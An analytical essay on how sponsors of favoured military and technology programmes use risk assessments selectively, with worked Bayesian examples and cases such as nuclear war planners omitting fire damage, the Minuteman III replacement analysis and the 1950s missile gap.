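# Selective use of risk assessments to justify favoured military and technology programmes

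## What a risk assessment is and when its use is selective

A risk assessment is a structured estimate of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Governments order such studies before they build a reactor, field a missile or open a laboratory for dangerous germs, and companies and state institutes now run comparable tests on AI models. The study is supposed to inform the decision, but the sponsor often wants the weapon, facility or technology before anyone has read it. Such a project is a favoured programme, and its supporters have a motive to believe some findings more readily than others, to understate the awkward ones, or to draw only the conclusions that suit them. It is hard to tell whether they have done so, because people who read uncertain evidence in good faith also disagree, often along similar lines.

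### The stages of an assessment

Suppose that a navy wants to store a new torpedo fuel at a depot beside a harbour town (the example is invented). The programme office first sets the question: what is the yearly chance of a fire inside the depot? The question is sensible, but it leaves out the lorries that will carry the fuel through the town and a possible second site forty kilometres up the coast, so even a careful answer could not show that the second site is better.

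Engineers then estimate how often a fire would occur. Records from depots that held the old fuel show about one fire for every 500 years of operation. The new fuel caught fire more easily in a few laboratory tests, and an estimate based on those tests is one fire in 50 years. The engineers cannot tell how closely the tests match conditions in a depot, so they report the whole range. Another team might have trusted the old records and reported only one fire in 500 years, which is one reason it matters who does the assessment.

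In the United States, several bodies outside the programme office do this kind of work. The Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes for Congress. The National Academies, private non-profit institutions, assemble committees of experts to advise the government. JASON, a group of mostly university scientists, studies technical questions for defence and other agencies, often in secret. Some governments have set up institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, to carry out AI safety evaluations. These are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, meant to show whether it is dangerous or fit for a particular use.

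The engineers' report on the depot runs to 200 pages, and the admiral in charge will read only one. An aide can write on that page that the yearly chance of a fire may be as low as 1 in 500, or that the chance of at least one fire over the depot's thirty-year life is between about 6 and 45 per cent. Few readers would guess that both statements come from the same estimate, a yearly chance between 1 in 500 and 1 in 50 (if the years are independent, 1 − 0.998³⁰ ≈ 0.06 and 1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45). Much of the dispute over the American reactor safety study of 1975 was about its summary.

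Next the admiral reads the page. The navy's rules set a risk threshold of 1 in 100 a year. The navy must act on a risk above the threshold and may accept one below it, and the engineers' range falls on both sides. The admiral sends the laboratory estimate back for further checks but asks nothing about the old records. Finally a minister defends the depot in parliament, saying that independent experts have studied it and that any delay would leave submarines without torpedoes. Both statements are true, although the experts never called the depot safe. The minister could also accept the higher figure and present it as a reason to build a larger, hardened depot. The US defence department did something similar in the 1980s, when it accepted the possibility of nuclear winter (the cooling predicted if smoke from fires in a nuclear war blocked sunlight for months or longer) and cited it in support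 of plans it already had.

Choices like these become more suspicious when they all favour the same side. Nobody in this story has written down a false number, and no single choice proves bad faith, because a study has to stop somewhere and a one-page summary has to leave out 199 pages.

Real decisions rarely follow such a neat order. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) reviewed research on how policy-makers use science and found wide agreement that they do not follow the textbook model of fixing a goal, listing the options, predicting the consequences and choosing the best fit. Herbert Simon had objected that people settle for an option that is good enough, since they never have complete information. Others pointed out how much decisions depend on value judgements. The report also noted that in almost every case no single person has the power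 to turn a finding into policy. There are exceptions, such as the formula that converts census counts into seats in Congress, but they are uncommon. Evidence-based programmes accounted for less than 0.2 per cent of US non-military discretionary spending in the 2011 fiscal year. The stages of the depot study are therefore best read as showing where findings pass from one group of people to another. They do not show when the navy made its decision, which may have been years earlier.

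### How officials use expert findings

The classic account of what officials want research for is *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) by Carol Weiss, an American scholar who had worked extensively with the US government. It sets out seven ways of understanding research use, and later writers have relied mostly on three ideas from her work.

The simplest use of research is problem-solving, in which research supplies information that an official needs to make a pending decision. Weiss thought this was rare. The National Research Council committee quotes her as saying that it takes "an extraordinary concatenation of circumstances" for research to sway a decision directly. She thought a process she called enlightenment was more common. In a 1977 article that Conaway recommends to readers in education, Weiss argued that officials use research more to understand a problem than to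 find solutions. Ideas spread gradually over five or ten years and change which options people think of at all. She acknowledged that the result could be "endarkenment", because many of the ideas that gain currency are oversimplified or wrong.

Another use of research is as political ammunition, where someone who has already taken a position cites research to support it. The minister who cites the 1-in-500 figure for a depot the navy chose long ago is using research this way. The National Research Council committee saw some benefit in this practice, though it sounds disreputable. Once officials argue from evidence, their opponents find it harder to ignore that evidence or leave it unchallenged, and over time more of the debate draws on research.

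Christina Boswell (2008), a political scientist at Edinburgh, took the idea further in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* by distinguishing instrumental use, where an organisation uses a finding to decide what to do, from two symbolic uses. In substantiating use, which is close to Weiss's ammunition, the organisation uses a finding to lend authority to a preference it already holds. In legitimising use, it points to its experts or research unit to show that it decides soundly, and the content of their work hardly matters. Spacing the fuel tanks further apart because of the laboratory tests would be instrumental use by the navy. Its use would be legitimising if it told the town council that it employs forty safety engineers, whatever those engineers had found.

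Boswell also proposed signs by which an outsider might tell the uses apart.

| Sign | Instrumental | Legitimising | Substantiating |
|---|---|---|---|
| What shapes the research | What the organisation needs in order to perform better | What outsiders expect a sound organisation to have | The points in dispute |
| Interest from decision-makers | Close, including the detail | Slight | Some, mainly in findings that help |
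| Publicity | No particular interest in it | Wide, about the existence of the research | Selective, aimed at the people who need persuading |

Her evidence in the 2008 article comes from the European Migration Network, which the European Commission set up in 2002 to supply research and data on immigration and asylum. She interviewed nine Commission and national officials, collected questionnaires from ten officials in the Commission's justice directorate, observed three of the Network's meetings and read its documents. The Network's stated purpose was instrumental, in that better data would improve policy, but its record fitted that purpose poorly. A study of asylum reception systems came out in May 2006, after the directive on the subject had taken effect, and another, on voluntary return, was due several months after ministers had discussed the topic. Few of the directorate's staff knew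 of the Network's studies, apart from the handful who coordinated it. Senior officials, meanwhile, saw a use for research on migrant health workers and highly skilled migrants, because studying a sensitive subject together might get reluctant governments used to the idea of cooperation.

Boswell calls her study a "plausibility probe" and does not claim that it tests her theory. She picked a directorate that was struggling for authority in a bitterly contested field, where symbolic uses were most likely to turn up. The study shows that such uses occur but does not measure how often. It also shows that an organisation need not have one settled purpose. The Commission's ideas about the Network changed by trial and error, and officials at different levels valued it for different reasons, so a phrase like "the ministry used the study to justify its plans" may cover several people using the study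 in different ways.

Symbolic use does not require a deliberate plan either. *The symbolic functions of knowledge* (Boswell, 2009) rejects theories that officials use research as part of a considered strategy to expand their power. Often they commission a study because that is what a respectable organisation does. In *Research impact on policy-making is often understood in instrumentalist terms*, Boswell (2014) looked back on her work on immigration policy in Britain, Germany and the Commission. She judged that much of the research policy-makers used, and probably most of it, served one of the two symbolic purposes, but added that the pattern might not hold as widely in more technical fields.

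Boswell's estimate does not carry over to weapons and reactors, which are more technical fields. A weapons office can meet her conditions for both instrumental and substantiating use. It is responsible for whether the weapon works, which gives it a strong reason to use findings instrumentally. It may also have to defend its budget against opponents who accept technical evidence as the way to settle the argument, and Boswell expects substantiating use in that situation. Publicity, which she treats as a sign of how research is being used, is less informative in defence. She reasons that officials publicise research that lends them authority and see little point in publicising research that merely changed what they did. A defence ministry has secrecy as a further reason for silence, so a historian can infer little from that silence.

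Daviter (2015), in *The political use of knowledge in the policy process*, objects that most writers treat political use as cover for positions already fixed, and overlook that officials also use findings to contest who should decide. If the main danger at the depot is fire, the town's fire authority can claim a say, whereas if the main danger is a gap in submarine patrols, the navy can keep the decision to itself. Daviter thinks such contests can change policy abruptly, where Weiss expected gradual change. The objection seems fair, since rival agencies and opponents put studies to political use as well as sponsors.

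### What counts as selective use

The National Research Council committee warned that all these categories are hard to apply to actual cases. Researchers cannot know what an official was thinking, and officials themselves probably cannot draw sharp lines between their own uses of a study. A definition based on motive would therefore be of little help with old files, so selective use should be judged by what officials did with the findings. It means crediting, describing or applying findings according to whether they help a favoured programme rather than how well the evidence supports them.

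Selective use in this sense differs from substantiating use. A minister who wanted the depot all along and defends it by quoting the engineers' full range is using the study to support an existing preference, but not selectively. People can also use a study selectively without noticing, so selective use does not require deceit.

Selective use differs from fabrication. In *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, the psychologist MacCoun (1998) reserves the word fraud for deliberate attempts to fabricate, conceal or distort evidence, and distinguishes it from advocacy, in which a person emphasises the helpful evidence without inventing or concealing anything. MacCoun regards advocacy as defensible where everyone knows that the speaker has taken a side, as in a courtroom. It becomes a problem when the audience takes it for a neutral account, as happens in much selective use.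 Selective use can also shade into fraud. An aide who leaves laboratory tests out of a one-page summary is being selective, but withholding those tests when parliament asks for all of them is concealment.

Organisations also have blind spots, which are dangers they miss without anyone wanting to hide them. The navy's safety manuals might cover blast and fire but include no method for estimating poisonous smoke, because the officers who wrote them had trained in explosives. The navy would then leave smoke out of its assessment of the depot, as it would for a site it opposed. MacCoun describes a similar "cold" bias in individuals, who make mistakes even though they are trying to be accurate and don't prefer any outcome. For instance, someone who wonders whether strict environmental rules reduce employment tends to look for places with strict rules and high unemployment, and forgets to look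 for those with strict rules and low unemployment. But a sponsor who learns of a blind spot and leaves it in place because it helps the programme has begun to use the assessment selectively.

Honest disagreement is the most serious rival explanation, and MacCoun's account of it can be put in numbers. In a simple Bayesian model, the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D is

p(H|D) = [p(D|H) / p(D)] × p(H).

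The fraction measures how strongly the data support the hypothesis, and p(H) is the prior, the probability a person gave the hypothesis before seeing the data. In this example, H is the claim that the new fuel is much more dangerous than the old one, and D is a failed ignition test. The town's fire chief and a navy chemist agree that a dangerous fuel would fail the test 80 per cent of the time and an ordinary one 20 per cent of the time. The fire chief thought the claim was as likely as not before the test, and now puts it at 80 per cent. The chemist, who has handled dozens of similar fuels without trouble, started at 10 per cent and ends at about 31 per cent. They still differ widely because they started with different priors, although they treated the test in the same way.

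Even people who agree on the probability can part company over the verdict. MacCoun gives a simple standard of proof,

p* = u(FP) / [u(FN) + u(FP)],

where u(FP) is how much a person minds a false alarm and u(FN) is how much that person minds missing a real danger. A fire chief who minds a missed danger nine times as much as a false alarm should call the fuel dangerous once the probability passes 10 per cent. An admiral who minds the false alarm nine times as much, because a needless delay would leave the fleet unarmed, should hold out until 90. At 80 per cent the two reach opposite conclusions, and neither has misread anything.

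Philosophers and statisticians still dispute how much people may rely on their personal priors. MacCoun argues more firmly that differing aversions to error can justify different verdicts, but not different readings of how much a given piece of evidence shows. No standard of proof would excuse the admiral's staff if they treated the ignition test as informative when the fuel passes and as worthless when it fails.

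### The symmetry check

The symmetry check is to consider whether officials would have treated the same evidence in the same way if it had counted against the programme. Michael Mahoney ran such a check as an experiment in a 1977 study that MacCoun describes. He sent experts in behaviour modification one of five versions of a manuscript, which differed only in their results and discussion. The experts rated the methods more highly when the results agreed with their own views. They were also more likely to spot a typing error, which Mahoney had left in by accident, when the results were unwelcome.

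Two years later Charles Lord and colleagues gave 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it two fictitious studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they do not. For half the students, they swapped the research methods between the studies. Students on each side preferred the study that agreed with them, and praised or faulted the same method depending on which result it supported. In a later experiment, the team removed this effect by telling people to consider how they would have judged the study had it come out the other way. Telling them to be unbiased had no effect.

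Scott Plous found a similar pattern in judgments about technology. News of a nuclear breakdown that stopped short of catastrophe left supporters of the technology feeling safer and opponents feeling less safe. Some of his subjects were military cadets and professional anti-nuclear activists, so the effect is not confined to psychology students. MacCoun cautions that biased reading shows up reliably in people with strong views but is hard to reproduce in people with moderate ones. The sponsors of a weapon and those who campaign against it tend to hold strong views.

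A historian cannot give the admiral a second report with the results reversed, so they have to look for the closest comparison in the files. The best evidence is two findings of similar quality that pointed in opposite directions and were treated differently. For example, the admiral's office might have sent the laboratory estimate to three outside reviewers but accepted the old records without question, although they concerned a different fuel. Drafts also help, because they show which sentences were removed between the engineers' version and the aide's. So does any rule the office wrote down before the results came in. If the office set its threshold at 1 in 100 and raised it to 1 in 40 after reading an estimate of 1 in 50, that is fairly strong evidence of selective use, unless the office can show an independent reason for the change.

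The files are often less clear than this. If every finding favoured the programme, there is no contrary finding to compare. If there was one, it may really have been weaker. A few laboratory tests of uncertain relevance deserve questions, and any careful officer might have ordered the admiral's extra checks. Spoken instructions leave no written record, and secrecy can leave researchers with only one side's papers. An official may also have had a genuine reason to fear one kind of error more than the other, which would justify closer scrutiny of one side, though that explanation is more credible if the official stated it before the results were known. In such cases a historian can say only that selective use is possible but unproven. Passing the check also doesn't show that an office read the evidence carefully, because an office that reads everything carelessly will pass too.

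Claims that someone has used a risk assessment selectively also need checking. MacCoun reports that partisans on both sides of a dispute tend to see the same news coverage as slanted against them. He was also surprised to learn from surveys that most scientists sponsored by the tobacco industry acknowledged that smoking causes lung cancer. He did not think this excused their professional conduct, but it undercut the assumption that they believed otherwise. A campaigner who tells the harbour town that the depot has a 45 per cent chance of a fire, without mentioning the engineers' lower figure of 6 per cent, is using their range as selectively as the aide did.

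## Setting the question and leaving effects out

Before engineers collect any data, somebody has to decide which harms to count, what to compare the new system with and which other options to consider. The navy's question about fires inside its invented depot, for example, left out the lorries in the town. The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of harms. Suppose the new depot would have a fire once in 100 years on average, and the navy now keeps its fuel in an older depot across the harbour, which has one every 60 years. The new depot would make the town safer than it is with the old one, but less safe than it would be with no fuel in the harbour at all. Both comparisons are sound, so the choice of baseline largely determines the verdict.

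The list of alternatives has a similar effect. An option that nobody lists cannot be chosen, and one listed without something it needs, such as the second site up the coast without the short road that would make it practical, will lose even if the figures are accurate. Such choices are hard to spot afterwards because reviewers usually check the calculation in front of them and do not ask what a different one would have shown. But an omission that suits the sponsor may have begun for reasons unrelated to the sponsor's wishes. American planning for nuclear war contains a very large omission of this kind.

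### Blast without fire

For decades, when US planners estimated what each nuclear weapon would destroy, they calculated its blast, the wave of pressure that crushes buildings, but left out the fires its heat would start. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Stanford scholar Lynn Eden drew on declassified documents and interviews to ask how well-funded, highly professional organisations could keep doing this for more than half a century after Hiroshima burned.

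In a mass fire, or firestorm, the heat of the explosion starts countless fires at once over a wide area. The fires merge and heat an enormous volume of air, which rises and pulls in cooler air from the edges at hurricane force, feeding the flames. Eden describes this process in the American Physical Society's *Physics & Society* (2005) and concludes that nobody inside the area would survive. The great fires of London and Chicago, by contrast, advanced along a front and took much longer. At Hiroshima, a 15-kiloton bomb (equal to 15,000 tons of TNT) burned out 4.4 square miles within hours. The American defence analysts Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich report in *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use* (2015) that nobody had predicted the firestorms in Japan, and that post-war investigators attributed most of the estimated 200,000 casualties to burns.

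Eden estimates that when a weapon of about 100 kilotons or more explodes over a city or suburb, fire damage would usually reach two to five times as far as blast damage. Since area grows with the square of distance, fire would cover four to twenty-five times as much ground. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports the same range from a 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon's office for research on weapons effects. Eden has also given a much lower estimate, which she called very conservative, that fire doubles the damage. Her best-known example is a 300-kiloton weapon exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon, which she expects to set 40 to 65 square miles alight.

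Leaving out fire damage affected the size of the arsenal because planners assign enough warheads to each target to reach a set chance of destroying it. Suppose (with invented numbers) that they want a 90 per cent chance of wrecking a factory, and that the blast from one warhead gives a 70 per cent chance. They will assign two warheads, because 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if the two succeed or fail independently. If counting fire would raise the chance for one warhead to 90 per cent, the second is unnecessary, but it still goes into the budget as a military requirement. Eden concludes that the United States built far more warheads, and far more destructive ones, than its own planning needed. Frankel and colleagues say more cautiously that fuller assessments might support a smaller arsenal. Counting fire would have made little difference to the number of warheads assigned to missile silos, which fire hardly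 harms.

Eden traces the omission to habits that the Air Force formed before nuclear weapons existed. Its planners wanted to destroy particular installations with high-explosive bombs, so its analysts learned to predict what blast does to a building. After the war, the teams that surveyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki also concentrated on blast, and treated fire damage as a nuisance that made the blast harder to measure. By the early 1950s, Air Force analysts had a system of "vulnerability numbers" that predicted blast damage well. The outside experts who helped them were civil engineers, who understood how structures fail but had no training in predicting fire. Before a 1953 test in Nevada, staff made a wooden house highly fire-resistant so that they could watch the blast destroy it.

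With each step, blast became easier to predict while fire remained poorly understood, and the people involved came to think of fire as unpredictable by nature. Eden calls this an organisational frame, meaning an organisation's settled way of defining its problems and what would count as a solution. Secrecy protected the frame because few outsiders could see the method and question it.

Some insiders questioned the first unified US plan for nuclear war. In November 1960, George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, visited the staff who were writing it. He reported that they had counted only blast and neglected fire and fallout, and he warned of "unnecessary and undesirable overkill". Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, had an aide tell the general in charge that counting only blast perhaps inflated the number of weapons required. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy,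 complained that even the damage to facilities in Hiroshima would not have met the plan's standard. Burke was not neutral, since he regarded the new planning staff as an Air Force bid for power.

The planners replied in a staff study of June 1961 that firestorms depend on too many conditions and "may or may not occur". They cited Nagasaki as a city where none had occurred. Eden, following the physicist Theodore Postol, thinks Nagasaki did have one, in a valley that acted like a chimney.

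The planners came close to changing their method thirty years later. From the late 1970s, federal agencies paid a small team under the physicist Harold Brode to develop ways to predict fire damage. In a 1983 report that Burr reprints in part, Brode and Richard Small argued that a nuclear explosion starts so many fires at once that a large-area fire is bound to follow, and that fire predictions could be as reliable as blast predictions. The controversy over smoke and climate brought the team more funding. By the early 1990s, the team had worked with military analysts to predict the combined damage from fire and blast at 50 and then 300 sample targets, and had shown how to fit the results into the existing system.

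Early in 1991, the government nearly adopted the method, but by the end of the year the project was dead. Eden blames the changed climate after the Cold War and a failure to persuade senior officers that the change was necessary and feasible. Vice-Admiral Michael Colley, the deputy director of the planning staff, did not think fire was predictable and saw no need to measure it. "To my mind, fire is gravy," he said. In October 2004, Eden found that the war plan still left fire out and that nobody was working to include it.

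### Why the omission looks like a blind spot

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* introduced Eden's article *City on Fire* (2004) with the claim that planners who ignored fire "were able to demand a far larger nuclear arsenal than necessary", which suggests a motive. The physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005), who reviewed her book for *Physics Today*, thought she was alleging a conspiracy and said he could find none. He saw poorly paid people working in secret and under pressure, and an agency that carried on as it always had. He also pointed out that nobody could reliably calculate mass fires until the 1980s, so planners in the 1950s had no reliable fire figures to put in their tables.

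In *Book Review on Fire*, a letter to Physics Today, Eden (2005) replied that she had argued vigorously against explaining the omission of fire by organisational interests. She had not alleged a conspiracy, and two insiders took her side. John Lewis, who had worked on weapons effects since 1951, wrote in the same exchange of letters that he would have had a role in any conspiracy and that there was none. He remembered a kind of "group-think". Test engineers had kept the heat and blast experiments separate to stop one effect from obscuring the other, and they did not control the timing of the tests, so they had little chance to study one result before the next explosion. Brode (2005), whose method the military had turned down, also doubted that anyone had left fire out on purpose. He had spent the first decades of his career refining predictions of blast because that was what the military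 cared about.

Zimmerman is right that the fire calculations came late, but this is a weaker excuse than it seems, partly because hardly anyone had funded them. Brode thought that early targeting might have been different if researchers had put as much effort into fire as into blast. In his 2005 reply to letters in Physics Today, Zimmerman himself pointed to a passage in Eden's book in which Brode says that planners could have included fire in 1948, 1954 or 1958.

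Zimmerman had a better objection to Eden's example of the Pentagon. His review got the details wrong, and he apologised, but he went on to argue that a burst at 1,500 feet was too low for a fair comparison with Hiroshima. Bursts of different power have comparable blast effects when their heights obey

h₁/h₂ = (W₁/W₂)^(1/3),

where h is the height and W the explosive power. The Hiroshima bomb exploded at about 1,800 feet. A 300-kiloton weapon is 20 times as powerful, and the cube root of 20 is about 2.7, so the matching height is close to 5,000 feet. Blast would reach further from that height, and fire would have a smaller lead. Brode defended the lower burst on the ground that the Pentagon has several underground levels, which an attacker would want to crush. Both heights are reasonable, for different targets. Even a critic of the planners' narrow question had to choose one of her own, and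 her choice affected how large the omission looked.

Scientists also had not settled how far anyone could predict such fires. In *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which had no stake in the war plan, said that researchers had studied mass fires intensively but had "no basis for estimating" their probability. A separate community of fire researchers modelled fire as spreading piece by piece and continued to dispute the work of Brode, who, like Postol, treated the burning region as a whole. In *Response to My Critics* (2006), Eden explained that she had found the physicists' reasoning convincing and so had treated the question as closed, but she acknowledged that they might be wrong. She had also looked for signs that officers avoided the subject out of horror or fear of public disgust, and had found none.

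The best evidence for a blind spot comes from a case where leaving out fire did not help the government. During the crisis between India and Pakistan in May 2002, American officials wanted to show both countries how terrible a nuclear war would be. They prepared an intelligence estimate of twelve million dead, but Eden points out that it counted only blast. If the government had left out fire only when doing so helped it, it would have included fire in that estimate. The habit also began before there was a nuclear arsenal to enlarge, and the Pentagon paid for much of the research that challenged it.

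In a 1957 letter, John Morse, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that a Pentagon study had criticised planners for overlooking "bonus" effects and had concluded that smaller weapons could do the same job. According to Morse, the Pentagon "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed every copy. If he was right, someone buried a finding because it was inconvenient, which a blind spot would not explain. But the only bonus effect Morse named was fallout, and no copy survives to show whether the study dealt with fire.

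The excuse also weakens with time. By 1961 the planners had heard the objection from the defence secretary, and by 1991 they had a working method for predicting fire damage. They rejected fire as too uncertain while relying on blast predictions that the Defense Nuclear Agency itself estimated could be wrong by up to 30 per cent in range. Nobody asked them whether they would have demanded the same certainty if fire had called for more warheads. Colley's remark that the attack was already devastating enough sounds more like indifference than a wish for a larger force. The omission is therefore best described as a blind spot until about 1960. After that, planners knew about it and kept it, but the evidence does not establish why.

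### Comparing an old missile with a new one

In the dispute over replacing the Minuteman III missile, unlike in the fire case, officials did consider the rival option, but critics object to the terms on which it was considered. The Air Force keeps about 400 of these long-range missiles in silos on the northern plains. It fielded the first in 1970, expected them to last ten years, and has since kept them working with new motors and guidance equipment. It plans to replace them with a new missile called Sentinel.

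The Pentagon normally compares ways of meeting a military need in a study called an analysis of alternatives. Amy Woolf, who followed nuclear forces for the Congressional Research Service, listed five options the Air Force was considering in 2013. It could keep the Minuteman III as it was until 2075, improve it step by step, put a new missile in fixed silos, build a mobile missile, or build a system based in tunnels. In its analysis of alternatives, completed in 2014, the Air Force favoured a new missile in the existing silos. It estimated that this and continuing with the old missile would each cost roughly $160 billion up to 2075. On those figures the new missile looked like the obvious choice, since it would also perform better.

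In *Siloed Thinking* (2021), Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that favours smaller arsenals, criticised the comparison. He objected to its end date of 2075. By then the Minuteman III would be more than a century old, so any estimate covering that span has to include the cost of refurbishing it repeatedly. With an end date of 2050, officials would have asked whether they could delay the purchase for twenty years and decide later how many missiles the country needed. Korda also questioned the assumption that the force must stay at about 400 missiles. Each test flight uses up a missile, so a force of fixed size eventually runs short of spares. If the Air Force kept 300 on alert and flew four tests a year, the hundred missiles it withdrew would supply twenty-five years of testing.

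Lauren Caston and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Air Force, reached a different answer on cost. They estimated in *The Future of the U.S. Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Force* (2014) that a new missile would cost almost twice as much as gradually modernising the old one, and perhaps three times as much. Their study and the Air Force's analysis used different assumptions, so neither refutes the other, but the gap between them shows how much the answer depended on choices officials made before adding up any costs.

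The Air Force had serious reasons for its terms. Rocket motors and electronics decay, suppliers disappear, and a missile that might fail in its silo is a poor deterrent. Officers expected rivals to build better missile defences, which an old design might not get past. The silos and command posts were also ageing and needed work in any case. A planner who believes the country will need land-based missiles for another half-century can reasonably compare costs over that period. The number 400 came from national policy, which the Air Force could not change by itself.

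Officials sometimes went further than these reasons allowed. In January 2021, Admiral Charles Richard, then the head of US Strategic Command, told reporters that the military could no longer extend the life of the Minuteman III. He said the missile was so old that some of its technical drawings no longer existed. He also said that extension was ceasing to be cost-effective, a weaker claim that is easier to defend. Listeners who accepted the stronger claim had no reason to compare costs, because it left replacement as the only option.

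In July 2024, the Pentagon put the cost of acquiring Sentinel at about $141 billion, 81 per cent above the 2020 estimate, and expected a delay of several years. That figure excludes the cost of running the missile for decades, so it cannot be compared directly with the earlier $160 billion. Much of the increase came from the launch sites, and in 2025 the Air Force said that it would have to dig new silos, although the 2014 analysis had counted on reusing the old ones. After a review required by law, the Pentagon decided to continue the programme, and its officials certified that no cheaper alternative would meet the military requirement. That may well be true, but the requirement itself had ruled out much of what the critics proposed.

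In September 2025, the Government Accountability Office reported in *ICBM Modernization* that the Air Force might have to operate the Minuteman III until 2050, about fourteen years longer than planned. Air Force officials told the auditors that this was feasible, though it carried risks from ageing parts and a limited supply of missiles for testing.

The symmetry check is unusually informative here because officials judged the same missile in two situations. A senior commander called a longer life for the Minuteman III impossible when it was an alternative to Sentinel, but officials called it feasible once Sentinel was late and the Air Force needed the old missile to fill the gap. The earlier statement may still have been sincere. Keeping a missile going until 2050 because nothing else is ready is a smaller task than making it meet every requirement until 2075, and engineers may have learned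 something in the four years between the statements. Officials can also accept risks in an emergency that they would be wrong to choose in advance. Even so, the later judgement suggests that a limited extension deserved a full comparison with the new missile in 2014, covering both risks and costs.

### How much a sponsor can gain by choosing the test

The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) how much a person can gain by choosing what to find out, even if they must report every result truthfully. In their example, a prosecutor decides how to investigate a defendant, and the judge knows how the investigation works. The same analysis applies to a programme office that designs a safety test for an official who decides whether to approve the system.

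Suppose that 30 per cent of systems are safe, and that the approver accepts a system only if it is at least 50 per cent likely to be safe. In terms of the standard of proof that MacCoun described, this approver considers accepting an unsafe system exactly as bad as rejecting a safe one. Without a test, the approver rejects every system, because each is only 30 per cent likely to be safe. With a perfect test, the approver accepts the 30 safe systems in every 100. The sponsor wants every system approved and chooses a test that passes all the safe systems and 3 in 7 of the unsafe ones. The results for 100 systems are as follows.

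| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Unsafe | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

After a pass, the probability that the system is safe is

p(safe | pass) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

That just meets the approver's standard, so 60 of the 100 systems win approval. The sponsor has doubled the number of approvals without reporting anything false. No test could win more approvals, because at least half of the approved systems must be safe and only 30 are.

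The result depends on several assumptions. The sponsor and the approver start from the same 30 per cent. The approver knows exactly how the test works and draws the correct conclusion from it, but cannot run another one. The sponsor can choose any error rate, must commit to the test before seeing any results, and cannot hide a failure. The approver also says yes at exactly 50 per cent, but this matters little because a slightly stricter test would break the tie and barely reduce the sponsor's chance of approval.

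Real approvers are often less well informed. One who wrongly believed that only 1 in 10 unsafe systems could pass the test would think a system that passed was about 81 per cent likely to be safe (0.3 / 0.37), when the true figure was still 50 per cent. A more demanding approver is better protected. If approval requires a 90 per cent likelihood that the system is safe, the sponsor can win approval for at most 33 systems in 100, and the test can pass no more than 1 in 21 unsafe systems.

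A lenient test, which never fails a safe system but sometimes passes an unsafe one, does not prove that its designer wanted approval regardless of the risk. An honest engineer might choose the same test if they thought delay would be very harmful. A weapons office also usually cannot control a test's error rate that precisely. The model is still a reason to ask who designed a test and how often a bad system would pass it. The same questions apply to cost comparisons and to the tests a developer chooses for its own AI model. If a cost comparison over a period ending in 2075 would favour a new missile whether or not it was the better purchase, the approver learns very little from the result.

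In the worked example, the approver gains nothing from the test. The 30 correct approvals and the 30 mistaken ones cancel out, so rejecting all 100 systems untested would have been just as good by the approver's own standard. An approver who could choose the test would have chosen the perfect one and approved only the 30 safe systems.

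## Believing the findings that help and discounting the rest

A sponsor with no say over the test can still decide which results to believe. Suppose a defence ministry wants a new missile and can justify it only if a rival country is building one. The minister initially thinks the chances of this are even. Four equally reliable analysts then report. Two conclude that the rival is building the missile, and two that it is not.

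Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here in the form of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each favourable report is three times as likely to reach the minister if the rival is building the missile as if it is not, so it multiplies the odds by three. Each unfavourable report divides them by three. A minister who counts all four gets

1 × 3 × 3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1,

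which is even odds, and still puts the chance at 50 per cent. A minister who ignores the unfavourable pair gets 1 × 3 × 3 = 9, and odds of nine to one are a probability of 90 per cent. An opponent of the missile who ignores the favourable pair ends at 10 per cent.

Officials discount unwelcome reports more often than they ignore them completely. If the minister divides the odds by only 1.5 for each unfavourable report, the odds are 9/2.25 = 4, a probability of 80 per cent. A discount like this may be justified, for instance if the analysts relied on an informant who had lied before. The favourable reports may also need a discount. If both came from the same defector, they should count as one, and with the unfavourable reports at full weight the odds fall to 3/9, a probability of 25 per cent. In both examples, the reason for the discount is how the analysts reached their conclusion, and it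 would apply whatever they had concluded.

Uneven scrutiny can have a larger effect, even if nobody misjudges a report. Suppose there are ten independent reports on each side, and outside reviewers would find a serious flaw in four of any ten. The minister sends them only the unfavourable ones, which leaves ten favourable reports against six. If each report changes the odds by a factor of three, a minister who began undecided now sees odds of 3⁴ = 81 to 1 and is almost 99 per cent sure. The reviewers were right to reject the four reports, but nobody checked the favourable ones, four of which also had serious flaws.

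### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and in October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In a special joint estimate that December, the American intelligence agencies said they expected the first ten or so Soviet missiles to be ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959, about 100 to be ready one year later, and 500 within two or three years of the first ones. The United States was well behind in testing its own missiles, and the expected Soviet lead became known as the missile gap.

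The agencies had little evidence. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and their flights over it ended when Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. By August 1960 the agencies disagreed so widely that their joint estimate (NIE 11-8-60) set out rival forecasts of the number of Soviet long-range missiles on launchers.

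| Forecast by | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 450 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 270 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 125 | 200 |

The Air Force, which wanted a large missile force, gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and gave the lowest.

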